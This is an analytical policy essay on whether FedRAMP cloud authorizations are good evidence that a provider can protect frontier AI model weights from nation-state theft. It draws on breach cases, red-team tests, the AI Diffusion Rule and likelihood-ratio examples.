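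Multifactor login, which FedRAMP requires, would probably have stopped an attacker who had only guessed a password. Microsoft says its current policy would have required it on that account. The company evidently knew about multifactor login and had adopted it widely, but had not applied it to a forgotten system. An assessor testing the government cloud would have had little reason to look for that system.

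The breach harmed agencies regardless of what the authorization covered, because the hackers stole their correspondence with Microsoft, some of which contained passwords and other credentials. CISA's emergency directive *ED 24-02* called this a "grave and unacceptable risk" and ordered the affected agencies to examine the stolen emails and reset compromised credentials.

The hackers also used what they had stolen to reach some of Microsoft's source code repositories. Source code is the closest thing to model weights in any of these cases, because it is valuable material that a company makes for itself and keeps on internal systems. Microsoft (2024) said in March that it had found no evidence that the hackers had compromised the systems it hosts for customers. That was reassuring for agencies worried about their own files, but an AI company could truthfully say the same after losing its weights.

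Microsoft's case also shows that an authorization's value as evidence about a provider's other systems depends on how much they share with the authorized one. Microsoft tells customers that most of the processes and technology behind its authorized Office 365 government plans are identical in the commercial plans. If so, the assessment is useful evidence about commercial Office 365, but it reveals very little about an abandoned test environment, which doesn't get the same processes or attention.

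### Commvault, and two government cases

Commvault, which sells backup software, advertises a government edition built on Azure Government in its June 2024 flyer, *FedRAMP High Authorized* (2024). Eight months later, Microsoft warned the company that a suspected nation-state hacker was active in Commvault's Azure environment. According to Commvault's *Notice* (2025), the intrusion affected a handful of customers, and the intruder didn't reach any of the backup data Commvault protects for them.

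CISA's *Advisory Update on Cyber Threat Activity Targeting Commvault’s SaaS Cloud Application (Metallic)* (2025) warned that hackers may have obtained some of the secrets Commvault stored for getting into its customers' Microsoft 365 systems. CISA suspected a wider campaign against cloud applications with default settings and excessive permissions. FedRAMP has controls on both, but neither Commvault nor CISA says whether those controls would have stopped this intruder. They also don't say outright that the government edition was unaffected, though they refer to Azure rather than Azure Government.

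The 2023 theft of US officials' email is harder to discount because the hackers got into Microsoft's cloud email service itself. They forged logins with a stolen Microsoft signing key, and the State Department noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did. A federal review board concluded in 2024 that Microsoft could have prevented the theft.

The most recent case is Cloud One, a platform that hosts applications for the Air Force. In November 2026, ThreatRoundup's *Air Force’s Cloud One Breached, Joining a Week of Federal Hacks* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that hackers had broken in, reportedly through an unidentified software flaw. Staff discovered the intrusion during an upgrade. SecurityWeek's *Hackers Got Into the Air Force Cloud Computing System* (2026), an Associated Press story, said the breach had not affected classified or mission-critical systems. The attacker is still unknown,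 so it is too early to count this as a state operation or to blame any commercial provider the platform runs on.

### Tests that imitate capable attackers

Real intrusions become public only if someone notices them. Red-team tests can also reveal intrusions that defenders missed, because the attackers know when they got in and can report how long they stayed.

CISA ran a simulated attack on an unnamed civilian agency in 2023, without warning the agency's defenders, and published the results in July 2024. Its team took full control of the agency's Windows network, reached its most sensitive systems and moved on to a partner organization. The defenders didn't notice for about five months. One way the team got in was through a server with a known, unpatched flaw, which the agency took more than two weeks to patch after CISA reported it.

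The target was an agency, not a FedRAMP provider, and providers may well have better security staff. But civilian agencies must follow the NIST catalog from which FedRAMP takes its controls. The test therefore shows that an organization can be subject to most of these requirements and still miss a skilled intruder for months. It can't show whether the agency had implemented them, though its slow patching suggests it hadn't implemented all of them well.

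An earlier CISA test, published in February 2023, is more encouraging about basic controls. CISA tested a large critical infrastructure organization whose security it considered mature. The organization's defenders detected nothing, even when CISA's team tried to provoke a response. But multifactor prompts kept the team out of one of the two sensitive business systems it sought, and the team ran out of time before reaching the other.

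An AI company could apply that result by putting strong authentication directly in front of the weights, as well as at the entrance to the network. The team's failure to reach the second system is less comforting, because a government would have kept trying.

In a third test, which CISA described in November 2024, the team got into another critical infrastructure organization through a back door left over from an outside firm's earlier security assessment. CISA chooses which tests to publish, presumably for their useful lessons, so we can't tell from three bad results how often organizations fail.

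Customers have rarely been able to arrange tests like these on a commercial provider. In its annual report for fiscal year 2021, the office of the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which oversees realistic testing of military systems, wrote that the department could not independently assess infrastructure owned by cloud vendors under existing contracts. The office asked for contracts that would allow "threat-realistic" assessments. Later contracts may be more permissive, but if the Pentagon, one of the largest and most demanding cloud customers, couldn't send its own red team against a provider, smaller customers had even less chance of doing so.

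### Does certification predict fewer breaches?

No published study appears to compare breaches at FedRAMP-authorized services with breaches at similar services that lack an authorization. Researchers have studied other certificates and standards, with mixed results.

The most favorable numbers come from the organizations that run certification programs. HITRUST, which certifies systems mainly in American health care, reported that 0.64% of its certified environments had a breach in 2022 and 2023. The British government says organizations with the controls in Cyber Essentials, its scheme for basic security, make 92% fewer insurance claims.

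A difference as large as 92% probably reflects some real protection, since most attacks on ordinary companies are unsophisticated. But organizations that seek a certificate are likely to be more careful in other ways too, and neither figure comes from an experiment that could separate the certificate's effect from that of the extra care. Both figures also depend on victims noticing the attack. Ransomware attackers demand payment and fraud shows up in the accounts, so these attacks lead to insurance claims, while a foreign government can copy files without causing a loss that the victim would notice and claim for.

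Selection can also work in the opposite direction, with less trustworthy applicants seeking certification. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications and Search Results*, Benjamin Edelman (2011) compared websites that had a TRUSTe privacy seal with sites that didn't, using separate data on which sites were safe. The sealed sites were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy. Edelman's explanation was that TRUSTe checked applicants only loosely, and dubious sites had the most to gain from looking respectable. Sites with a rival seal, which had somewhat stricter requirements, were slightly more likely to be trustworthy than sites without it.

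FedRAMP is far more expensive and intrusive than a website seal, so it is unlikely to attract worse companies than average. Of the FedRAMP classes, Class A is the most like such a seal.

*Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector* (Juhee Kwon and Eric Johnson, 2014) followed American health-care organizations over time. Those that invested in security before suffering a failure had fewer failures later, but the benefit was weaker when outside pressure had prompted the investment. This fits FedRAMP's complaint that Rev5 providers aimed for the minimum. It also suggests that a company's reason for adopting a safeguard is some evidence of how much it helps, although hospitals around 2010 differ greatly from AI laboratories in 2026.

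In *Compliance Cautions*, a 2020 paper at the NDSS security conference, Rock Stevens and colleagues examined three American standards, for tax data, payment cards and the electric grid, to find what could still go wrong at an organization that fully complied. They identified 148 issues of varying severity.

The researchers then asked experts at organizations that used the standards to check 49 of the issues. The experts confirmed that 36 were present in their own environments and judged that another 10 could plausibly occur elsewhere. FedRAMP was not among the three standards, and its rules have changed a great deal since, so the count doesn't apply to it directly. But the experts dismissed only three of the 49 issues, so perfect compliance with those standards still left real gaps. The missing limits on copying model weights are the same kind of gap.

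### Why the cases don't add up to a failure rate

The number of known breaches per authorized service is a poor measure of how well those services are defended, partly because hackers don't choose targets at random. If hackers attacked an authorized provider ten times as often as another company, and each attempt was half as likely to succeed, the authorized provider would suffer five times as many breaches despite being better defended. Microsoft appears repeatedly in these cases at least partly because so many governments and companies keep valuable data on its systems.

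There is also no good comparison group. A fair one would consist of companies that never sought an authorization but are of similar size, with similar customers and equally attractive data. Few such companies exist, because large cloud companies with valuable customers usually want to sell to the government.

Disclosure rules also differ. The public learned about the Treasury breach from a letter that federal law required Treasury to send to Congress. A company with no federal customers might have kept a similar intrusion quiet. Authorized providers could therefore look worse simply because more of their breaches become public.

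Many state intrusions also stay hidden for a long time. In August 2026, federal authorities disrupted a Chinese-backed campaign that had used hijacked internet-connected devices against critical sectors and federal agencies for years (Jones, 2026, *Federal authorities disrupt China-backed hacking operation targeting US critical infrastructure*). F5, which makes networking equipment used across the government, disclosed in October 2025 that a nation-state attacker had gained long-term access to its systems (CyberScoop, *CISA warns of imminent risk posed by thousands of F5 products*). A count of known breaches made a year earlier would have missed the F5 intrusion.

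Official records can also omit problems. In September 2025 CISA issued an emergency directive about possible break-ins through Cisco devices, and FedRAMP asked providers to report whether they were affected. FedRAMP (2025) told agencies to assume that providers that did not respond were unaffected. FedRAMP later acknowledged that messages about the directive had failed to reach many providers, so this assumption also covered providers that had never received the request.

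## Where has FedRAMP been used as a test of security for AI models and their weights?

The AI Diffusion Rule, a US export rule of January 2025, made FedRAMP's High baseline one of its conditions for protecting model weights. The government never enforced the rule and removed most of it in November 2026, but the text still shows what officials thought they had to add to FedRAMP High to protect weights.

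The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control agency, wrote the rule, which restricted exports of advanced AI chips and added a new control on exports of certain models' weights. According to Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule*, the control covered closed-weight models, whose developers keep the weights private, if training had taken more than 10^26 computing operations. Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* describes the rule's aim as limiting adversaries' access to what they need to build and train advanced AI. Restricting chips makes it harder for a rival government to train a model, but that government wouldn't need to train one if it obtained a finished model's weights.

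### What BIS took from FedRAMP

A data center operator had to meet the security conditions to become a "validated end user", a status that let it receive advanced chips without a separate license for each shipment. Before using a license exception to send controlled weights abroad, a company had to make sure that the facility storing them met the same conditions, as Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains. BIS gave companies until January 15, 2026, to comply.

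BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, a question-and-answer page, summarized the main condition as "compliance with FedRAMP High for chips and data security". The legal text, BIS's *Data Center VEU Authorization Guidelines*, didn't require a FedRAMP authorization. It required a data center to follow the NIST catalog in a way "consistent with the security requirements associated with FedRAMP High", and also to carry out nine named controls. Every year, a FedRAMP-recognized assessor that had already assessed a High service had to attest to BIS that the data center complied, and FedRAMP's own reviewers had no role.

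BIS therefore used FedRAMP's list of controls and its assessors, but not its review. FedRAMP's scope depends on federal customer data. BIS instead required operators to treat advanced model weights, and secret techniques for training advanced models, as High for confidentiality, integrity and availability, so assessors would have had to cover the weights even if no agency's data was involved.

The nine extra controls include testing the building's security by trying to break in, guards at all hours and a security operations center. But one of the nine, PS-7 on contractors' staff, was already in NIST's High baseline. Another, CM-7(4), lets any program run unless it is on a banned list, while High already had the stricter requirement that only approved programs run. None of the nine requires a second person to approve a copy of the weights.

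### The conditions written for weights

BIS wrote more useful conditions in a separate paragraph on AI security. Operators had to keep controlled weights on dedicated devices that no other organization used. They also had to review every interface that gave access to the weights, determine how much output it needed to function, and limit it to that amount. If someone could still extract the weights within six months under that limit, the interface could offer only a narrow, well-defined service, such as answering prompts or fine-tuning the model.

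The six-month test is stricter than it sounds. If a model's weights fill 500 gigabytes, sending them out over six months requires an average of only 32 kilobytes per second. An ordinary gigabit office connection is nearly 4,000 times faster and could move the same files in a little over an hour. Researchers could have kept general command-line access to machines holding the weights only if the company limited their output to less than 32 kilobytes per second.

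The table compares some of the conditions with FedRAMP High. The last column shows whether the yearly attestation had to cover them.

| Condition in the AI Diffusion Rule | FedRAMP High | Yearly attestation by an assessor? |
|---|---|---|
| Treat weights as High-impact information | Scope depends on federal customer data | Yes |
| Test physical defenses by trying to break in | Not required | Yes |
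| Keep weights on dedicated devices | Sharing hardware is allowed | No |
| Limit the output rate of every interface to the weights | No cap on volume | No |
| Exclude people who worked for the governments, militaries or intelligence services of China and other listed countries | Staff screening, but no check for foreign pressure | No |

The "No" entries are a serious weakness. The assessor had to attest only to the NIST controls, so a company could have passed its yearly check without anyone independent measuring an output rate. BIS had the power to audit records and facilities and to revoke an operator's status, a strong sanction if the operator needs chips. But BIS would have had to check the conditions most closely related to weight theft itself.

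The rule also required security plans to consider "the capabilities, intentions, and opportunity of an adversary", which FedRAMP's baseline doesn't require. But because it was an export rule, a laboratory that kept its weights in its own American data centers and didn't want validated status could apparently have ignored all these conditions.

### The withdrawal, and the rules since

On May 13, 2025, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind and replace the rule. BIS called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and said it would likely hold back American innovation. Nvidia, which makes most of the affected chips, had opposed it from the start, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025). Both objected to the rule as a whole, so its withdrawal isn't evidence that anyone found FedRAMP High too strict or too weak for protecting weights.

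The rule's security conditions were still in the Code of Federal Regulations in August 2026, despite the announced rescission. The law firm Pillsbury said companies were left to make their own risk-based decisions about compliance, and in November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the head of GAO to determine whether the press release announcing the rescission counted as a rule. BIS sent a replacement to the White House for review on February 26, 2026, but withdrew it on March 13, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

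BIS formally rescinded most of the rule on November 19, 2026, including the export classification for model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The conditions on storing controlled weights therefore no longer apply to any weights. The new rule mainly concerns data centers that rent large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and other countries under US arms embargoes. BIS (2026) presented it as a way to stop those companies from getting around chip restrictions, which is a different problem from theft of an American company's models.

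Congress took another approach in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026, enacted in December 2025. Section 1513 requires the Pentagon to write a framework for the physical and cyber security of the AI it buys, then add it to its procurement rules and to CMMC, its program for contractors. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) says the requirements will apply to contractors that develop, deploy, store or host AI for the department. Congress also told the Pentagon to weigh costs against benefits when tailoring the requirements, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025).

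Section 1513 sets up a separate standard instead of relying on a FedRAMP authorization. That standard could be stricter for weights, because the top level of CMMC already uses some of NIST's requirements for persistent attackers. But the protection will depend on the requirements the Pentagon writes, and on whether a contractor has to apply them to the laboratory where it trained the model or only to the copy it supplies.

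Section 6601 of the same act directs the National Security Agency's AI Security Center to develop guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft or sabotage by nation-states, Lawfare reported. Companies don't have to follow guidance, but an intelligence agency knows far more than FedRAMP's assessors about how such thefts happen.

### What the AI companies hold

Several leading AI companies offer products with a FedRAMP authorization, but the authorization often belongs to another company. The table shows the situation in late 2026.

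| Developer | Product | Level and path | Holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform, FedRAMP versions | Moderate, now Class C; 20x pilot | OpenAI |
| Anthropic | Claude for Government | High; Rev5 | Palantir |
| Anthropic | Claude on Amazon's and Google's government offerings | High; Rev5 | Amazon and Google |
| Anthropic | Claude Enterprise | In process for Moderate; 20x | None yet |
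| Google | Vertex AI, its platform for building and running AI | High; Rev5 | Google |
| Meta | Selected Llama models on Amazon's GovCloud | High; Rev5 | Amazon |

The High authorizations must all be under Rev5, because 20x doesn't offer that level yet. OpenAI received its 20x authorization in April 2026, before Perplexity completed the first full 20x Class C process, so it belongs to the pilot. Since October, FedRAMP has labeled pilot certifications separately on the Marketplace. Agencies can also get OpenAI's models through Microsoft, whose cloud hosts tools that FedRAMP had cleared earlier, according to FedScoop.

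In September 2025 FedRAMP put OpenAI's ChatGPT on a priority list for AI services, which came with extra support before and after authorization. FedRAMP's stated reasons that ChatGPT Enterprise qualified included its enterprise features and guarantees that customers' data would be kept separate and protected. Those are sensible priorities for agencies, but they have little to do with protecting the model's weights.

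OpenAI (2026) announced the authorization without mentioning its training or research systems. OpenAI says agencies can see the assessment scope in its Trust Portal, so an agency official could find out whether it covers those systems. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform for FedRAMP*, the authorized products are distinct versions of the commercial ones and started with fewer features.

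Anthropic's *Claude for government*, a page for public-sector customers, calls the product "FedRAMP-High authorized", but the product runs inside Palantir's boundary and FedRAMP lists it under Palantir's name. Anthropic says that its own API and Claude Enterprise are not authorized. It doesn't mention its training systems, and nothing about the arrangement suggests that Palantir's assessor examined them.

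New Claude models usually reach the government product shortly after their commercial release, so a new model's weights are on systems without a FedRAMP authorization before the authorized environment gets a copy. Each extra host also adds machines and administrators to defend, so offering Claude through more authorized clouds could make theft slightly easier, even if each cloud is well run.

Anthropic points out that "AI models are software components, not cloud services", and that FedRAMP certifies only cloud services. For example, Amazon offers Meta's Llama models in a FedRAMP High environment, as Washington Technology's *AWS GovCloud gets high-level security approvals for Anthropic and Meta AI models* (2025) reported. Meta publishes the weights for anyone to download, so the High authorization protects what agencies type into Llama rather than the weights.

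Google may be the hardest case to judge from outside because it both develops models and runs the authorized cloud. An assessment of that cloud probably reveals more about Google's general security than Palantir's assessment reveals about Anthropic's. But it doesn't show that an assessor examined the machines where Google's researchers work on unreleased models.

### What the companies claim about nation-states

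The companies' safety policies address theft by governments more directly than their FedRAMP pages do. Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy as of May 2025, the ASL-3 security standard was supposed to protect against criminals, corporate spies and state programs that use broad, untargeted techniques. The policy explicitly excluded state-sponsored programs that specifically target the company, for example with novel attacks or compromised insiders.

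When Anthropic put those measures in place that month, it described two-person approval for access to weights and early limits on outgoing bandwidth. FedRAMP High requires neither. Anthropic had gone beyond High in two of the most relevant respects and still didn't claim to be safe from a determined government, so it would be odd to infer more security from Palantir's authorization than Anthropic claimed for itself.

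Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework used RAND's security levels. It recommended roughly SL2 for models that could give serious help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction, and up to SL4 for models that could automate AI research. These recommendations did not describe Google's security at the time.

Both companies revise these policies often, and models have become much more capable since 2025, so the current versions may commit them to more. The claims are also the companies' own, whereas a FedRAMP assessor has to check a provider's claims. But an outsider can learn more about weight theft from an unverified policy that names the attackers it excludes than from a verified assessment that did not cover them.

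### Should a rule on weights use FedRAMP?

BIS is the clearest official supporter of using FedRAMP to test the security of AI models and their weights, since it wrote FedRAMP High into the Diffusion Rule. The practical case for this is strong because FedRAMP already has a baseline and accredited assessors, and many AI companies rent servers from clouds that have been through the process. A regulator starting from nothing would have to write hundreds of requirements, train people to check them and decide what happens to those who fail. BIS could add to FedRAMP a sanction companies would care about, the loss of access to chips.

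The case against using FedRAMP High alone rests largely on NIST's own warning about persistent attackers and on work by Nevo and colleagues at RAND. BIS added limits on output rates, so it evidently didn't think High was enough either.

FedRAMP keeps changing, which changes any rule that refers to it. Since January 2025, FedRAMP has let providers choose most of the values it used to set in the High baseline. A company could therefore meet the same export condition with weaker security than BIS expected when it wrote the rule.

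I think the Diffusion Rule had roughly the right structure, with FedRAMP High as a minimum and separate conditions for weights, but it should have required assessors to test those conditions too. An ordinary assessor could easily measure whether an interface can send out more than 32 kilobytes per second, and the result would be better evidence about weight theft than most of the 410 controls in the High baseline.

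## How far should an authorization shift a security estimate?

BIS treated FedRAMP High as a useful minimum for protecting model weights, but evidently didn't think it was enough. Likelihood ratios can put rough numbers on that kind of judgment. A likelihood ratio measures how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. To update an estimate, multiply the earlier odds by the ratio:

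posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Prior odds are the odds before seeing the evidence, and posterior odds are the odds afterwards. A probability of 50% equals odds of 1 to 1, and 10% equals odds of 1 to 9.

An authorization is strong evidence for a claim only if providers for whom the claim is false seldom get one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* describes evidence as supporting a hypothesis "by undermining its competitors". If every provider passed, an authorization would be equally likely whether the claim was true or false (a likelihood ratio of 1), so it should not change our estimate.

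### Two worked examples

The numbers in these examples are illustrative, because nobody has published real ones.

Suppose there is initially a 50% chance that a provider patches, logs and controls access competently. If 90% of competent providers get an authorization and 30% of the others do, learning that this provider has one triples the odds that it is competent from 1:1 to 3:1, which raises the estimate to 75%.

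Now suppose the claim is that a provider could stop a nation-state, meaning that it would probably keep a leading state hacking group from copying its weights for a year. Suppose also that the prior is 10%, and that 90% of providers that could do this get an authorization, along with 60% of those that couldn't. The likelihood ratio is then 1.5, so an authorization moves the odds from 1:9 to 1:6 and raises the estimate only to about 14%.

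The 60% is close to what the example about competence implies. If 500 of 1,000 providers are competent, and 100 of those could also stop a nation-state, then the 900 that couldn't include 400 competent providers and 500 that aren't competent. If 90% of the 400 and 30% of the 500 get an authorization, then 510 of the 900 have one, or 57%. The share is this high because an authorization mostly separates competent providers from careless ones, and a nation-state could defeat many of the competent ones too.

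### Which inputs matter most

The table varies the inputs for the claim about stopping a nation-state.

| Change | Prior | Authorized if true | Authorized if false | Estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 90% | 60% | 14% |
| Every strong provider gets one | 10% | 100% | 60% | 16% |
| Many strong providers don't | 10% | 50% | 60% | 8% |
| Half as many weak providers get one | 10% | 90% | 30% | 25% |
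| Few weak providers get one | 10% | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| Lower prior | 2% | 90% | 60% | 3% |
| Higher prior | 30% | 90% | 60% | 39% |

The estimate depends most on the prior and on the share of weak providers that are authorized. A higher share among strong providers barely raises it, because that share can't exceed 100%. For an authorization alone to raise the estimate from 10% to 90%, strong providers would have to be 81 times as likely as weak ones to have one. Even if every strong provider had one, no more than about 1.2% of weak providers could have one for that to hold. FedRAMP High is very unlikely to be that selective, because it doesn't require several of the protections that would contain a capable state.

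It is hard to measure how often weak providers pass, but researchers have tried to do so for payment card security certification. For *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2020) built an online shop with deliberate security flaws and paid six scanning services to check it against the card industry's rules. All six certified it while it still had major flaws. Some did so even after detecting a problem that should have failed it automatically, such as a database that anyone could reach over the internet.

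Those services charged $250 to $2,995 a year to scan a site remotely, while one provider told GAO that its FedRAMP assessor cost about $367,000. FedRAMP assessors surely catch far more. But the scanning services were less strict than the card industry's written rules, so a demanding standard doesn't by itself ensure that few weak applicants pass.

The ratio can fall below 1, as it probably did for TRUSTe's privacy seal. Edelman, in *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, estimated that 5.4% of sites with the seal were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of other sites. If only a small share of sites had the seal, its ratio as evidence of trustworthiness was about 0.45, so seeing it should have made visitors slightly more suspicious. TRUSTe (2006) disputed the study and said its process was rigorous, with 12% of applicants failing on average. That failure rate doesn't show that the ratio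 was above 1, because the ratio depends on whether the untrustworthy applicants were the ones that failed.

A higher FedRAMP class should have a higher ratio, but perhaps only slightly. *sec-certs* (2023) examined products certified under Common Criteria, an international scheme with several levels of assurance. A product's assurance level was almost unrelated to its number of known vulnerabilities (a rank correlation of −0.02, on a scale from −1 to 1). Products at higher levels did have somewhat less severe vulnerabilities on average (−0.28). Extra scrutiny may therefore do more to prevent the worst flaws than to reduce the total number, though the study could count only publicly reported flaws.

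### Why lacking an authorization says little

If the rates in the example about competence applied to every company, only 10% of competent providers would lack an authorization, compared with 70% of the others. Lacking one would then lower a 50% estimate of competence to 12.5%. That might be fair for a company that had spent years trying to get authorized, but the rates are different when companies that never applied are included, and there are many of those.

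Suppose that among companies with valuable data, 10% of the competent ones and 5% of the others have an authorization. Learning that a company has one would then raise the estimated chance that it is competent from 50% to 67%, but learning that it lacks one would lower that chance only to 49%.

Some very well-protected systems can't get an authorization. By law, FedRAMP covers only cloud services that process unclassified information for agencies, and it may not list or certify anything outside that scope (FedRAMP, 2026). A classified system or a completely isolated research cluster would therefore not appear on the Marketplace.

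Losing an authorization is more informative about a provider's security than never having had one, but the reason matters. Removal by FedRAMP for leaving serious flaws open is stronger evidence about a provider's defenses than removal for ignoring email.

### Why two authorizations don't count twice

If an AI company points to both its own authorization and that of the cloud it runs on, the two likelihood ratios should not be multiplied, because multiplying works only if the second authorization adds independent information. If each ratio were 3, multiplying them would give 9 and wrongly raise a 50% estimate to 90%.

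The tenant's assessor relies on the host's assessment for inherited controls, so one error by the host's assessor can affect both packages. And since 20x was designed for services on authorized hosts, a tenant with a 20x authorization probably has an authorized host, so confirming that the host is authorized should hardly change the estimate.

Common Criteria has the same problem, because certified products often contain other certified products. *sec-certs* reports that ROCA, a flaw in a cryptographic component, affected 16 certified smart cards. Because the cards shared that component, their certificates were not 16 independent checks of it.

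Approvals by many agencies overlap too, because, as FedRAMP acknowledges, officials sometimes adopt a service without reviewing its package.

### The listing and the package

A service's listing is its public entry on the FedRAMP Marketplace, and its package is the evidence behind that entry. The ratios in the examples are based on the listing alone, so they average over excellent providers and ones that barely passed. Someone who can read the package can judge the particular provider instead of relying on that average.

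FedRAMP's *Certification Data Sharing* (2026) requires providers to publicly name their assessor and list the services in scope in enough detail that customers can tell what is covered without the package. This applies to new Rev5 authorizations from January 2027 and starts to apply to existing ones that August. Outsiders should then be able to check whether a particular AI product is covered, but they still won't see its test results.

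FedRAMP also considered making the listing more selective. Its January 2026 proposal had six levels, two of which were only for providers that had met nearly all of FedRAMP's recommendations and needed no corrective action for a year. None of the four classes it adopted is equivalent to those two levels.

The table shows how four parts of the package could change an estimate of how well a provider protects its weights.

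| Part of the package | Would raise the estimate | Would lower it |
|---|---|---|
| Open weaknesses | Few old entries, with specific reasons and fixes | Long-standing flaws in login or key systems, or repeated downgrades from High with thin explanations |
| Penetration-test report | Testers with an engineer's account tried to copy the weights and failed | The provider refused attack vectors, or the systems holding the weights were out of scope |
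| Responsibility matrix | The company can show that it carries out every duty its host leaves to it | Nobody has assessed the company's share, such as who can decrypt the weights |
| Oversight conditions | None, or old ones that FedRAMP has closed | A warning about unknown risks, or a current corrective action plan |

Oversight conditions may be the quickest part of a package to read. Under a corrective action plan, FedRAMP can require a provider to report more about its vulnerabilities or to get approval before making significant changes. If FedRAMP attached a warning like the one for GCC High to 5% of packages from providers that could stop a nation-state, and to 20% of packages from those that couldn't, finding one would cut the estimate from 14% to 4%.

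For an older Rev5 service, the assessor's briefing to the agency is also useful, because FedRAMP tells assessors to identify external services they left out of testing so that the agency's official knows which risks to accept. For 20x Class C, FedRAMP's *Certification Package Overview* (2026) requires providers to include the assessor's overall summary and to update the package at least every two weeks.

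### Who can read the package

Most outsiders who worry about model weights can't read a provider's authorization package. Under the old Rev5 system, FedRAMP gave agency officials and their contractors 60 days' access to Low and Moderate packages. According to FedRAMP, to get access they needed a government or military email address and a form signed by the agency's authorizing official. Providers kept their High packages and restricted them to people with a need to know.

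Providers are now moving their packages to "trust centers", online repositories that they choose and control, and have until August 2027 to finish. They must share the package with FedRAMP and with agencies that use the service, and FedRAMP encourages them to share it with potential customers too. They can turn down an agency they don't want to do business with if they tell FedRAMP within five business days. Journalists, researchers and commercial customers have no right to see the package.

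A provider can publish some or all of its package if that is unlikely to harm the service. FedRAMP tells providers to leave out details that would help an attacker, and says a secure provider should expect that the package might leak. So an AI company could probably show much of its package to a trusted outside expert without great risk. But refusing would be only weak evidence of a problem, because well-protected companies also like to keep such documents private.

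### Better evidence about nation-states

Even a full package mostly covers what FedRAMP requires. Other evidence can be much better at separating strong providers from weak ones. The table ranks four kinds by how much they might change the 14% estimate, again using illustrative rates.

| Evidence | Seen if the provider could stop a nation-state | Seen if it couldn't | Ratio | Estimate afterwards |
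|---|---|---|---|---|
| It protects the weights in a long, realistic test attack | 70% | 10% | 7 | 54% |
| An independent check confirms strict limits on copying weights | 80% | 20% | 4 | 40% |
| It has no known intrusion by a state | 90% | 75% | 1.2 | 17% |
| It receives general government threat briefings | 50% | 50% | 1 | 14% |

A test that imitates a capable attacker comes first because, if the terms are demanding, it is hard to pass without good security. The company should publish what the testers were trying to reach, how long they had, what access they started with and whether the defenders knew about the test. Six months with an ordinary engineer's account and instructions to copy the weights would be a serious test. Passing a two-week test against a public website should barely change anyone's mind. No commercial team has all the resources of a major intelligence service, so even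 a good result leaves considerable doubt. A bad result is more conclusive, because a government could probably do whatever the testers did.

Independent checks of weight-specific protections are the second-best evidence. An assessor can measure the output limit on each interface, or try to copy the weights without a second person's approval. FedRAMP doesn't require these protections, so weak providers are less likely to have them. A realistic test is better because an attacker may find a route that the checks didn't cover.

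A clean intrusion history is poor evidence of security because state hackers can go unnoticed for years, so weak providers often have one too. A known intrusion is more informative and, with the rates in the table, would lower the 14% estimate to 6%. The details could shrink or reverse that drop, since a provider that quickly caught a skilled intruder has shown that its monitoring works.

Government threat briefings help defenders, but they usually describe the attackers rather than the company. A warning that a foreign agency is targeting AI laboratories should lower the security estimate for all of them, because each is more likely to face a determined attack, but it does little to show which ones would withstand it. However, a briefing that hackers are already inside a particular company would outweigh almost all other evidence.

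These ratios overlap too. A company with strict copying limits is more likely to pass a test attack, so multiplying 7 by 4 would count some strengths twice.

### Three decisions

Suppose an agency wants to buy an authorized Class C service for scheduling meetings. It needs a competent provider, and a 75% chance that the provider is competent may well be enough to start from when a breach would do limited harm. The agency can improve on that estimate with little effort by reading the authorization package. FedRAMP tells agencies to confirm that they are using the certified version and to decide whether it suits their own data and settings. The agency should authorize its own system that uses the service, not the service by itself.

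FedRAMP (2026) also recommends considering the third-party resources the service depends on. An agency that prefers Rev5 for its penetration test can't require it unless the agency's head or a delegate finds a demonstrable need. FedRAMP advises agencies to stop using Class A services after 12 months unless the provider is seeking a higher class. This approach seems about right for a scheduling tool, where a six-month test attack would cost far more than it was worth.

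If a regulator makes authorization a condition for getting advanced chips, careless companies will try harder to obtain it. Suppose this doubles the share of careless providers that are authorized, from 30% to 60%. An authorization would then raise a 50% estimate to 60% instead of 75%.

The rule could still improve security, because some companies would fix real problems to pass. If it raised the share of competent companies from 50% to 70%, an authorized company would have a 78% chance of being competent, even though the authorization had become weaker evidence. FedRAMP is therefore more useful to a regulator for raising minimum security than for identifying the best companies.

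The regulator should accept an equivalent assessment for systems that FedRAMP can't certify, and require that assessment to cover the weights. The rule should also guarantee the regulator access to the package, since a provider doesn't have to share it with an agency that isn't a customer.

Approval to hold frontier weights depends on whether the provider could stop a nation-state from stealing them. A 14% probability that it could is far too low when a theft could be disastrous and impossible to reverse. If the approver wanted 90% confidence, the remaining evidence would need a combined likelihood ratio of 54. The realistic test and the independent check in the table would raise the estimate to 82% at most, and less after allowing for their overlap.

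Even the 14% applies only if assessors examined the systems that will hold the weights. If they examined only a separate government product, the authorization should count for less. An approver could reasonably require an authorization covering those systems, to avoid spending time on basic problems, and then base the decision on the results of test attacks and checks on copying. Until those results are good enough, the provider could hold older or less capable models, whose theft would do less damage.
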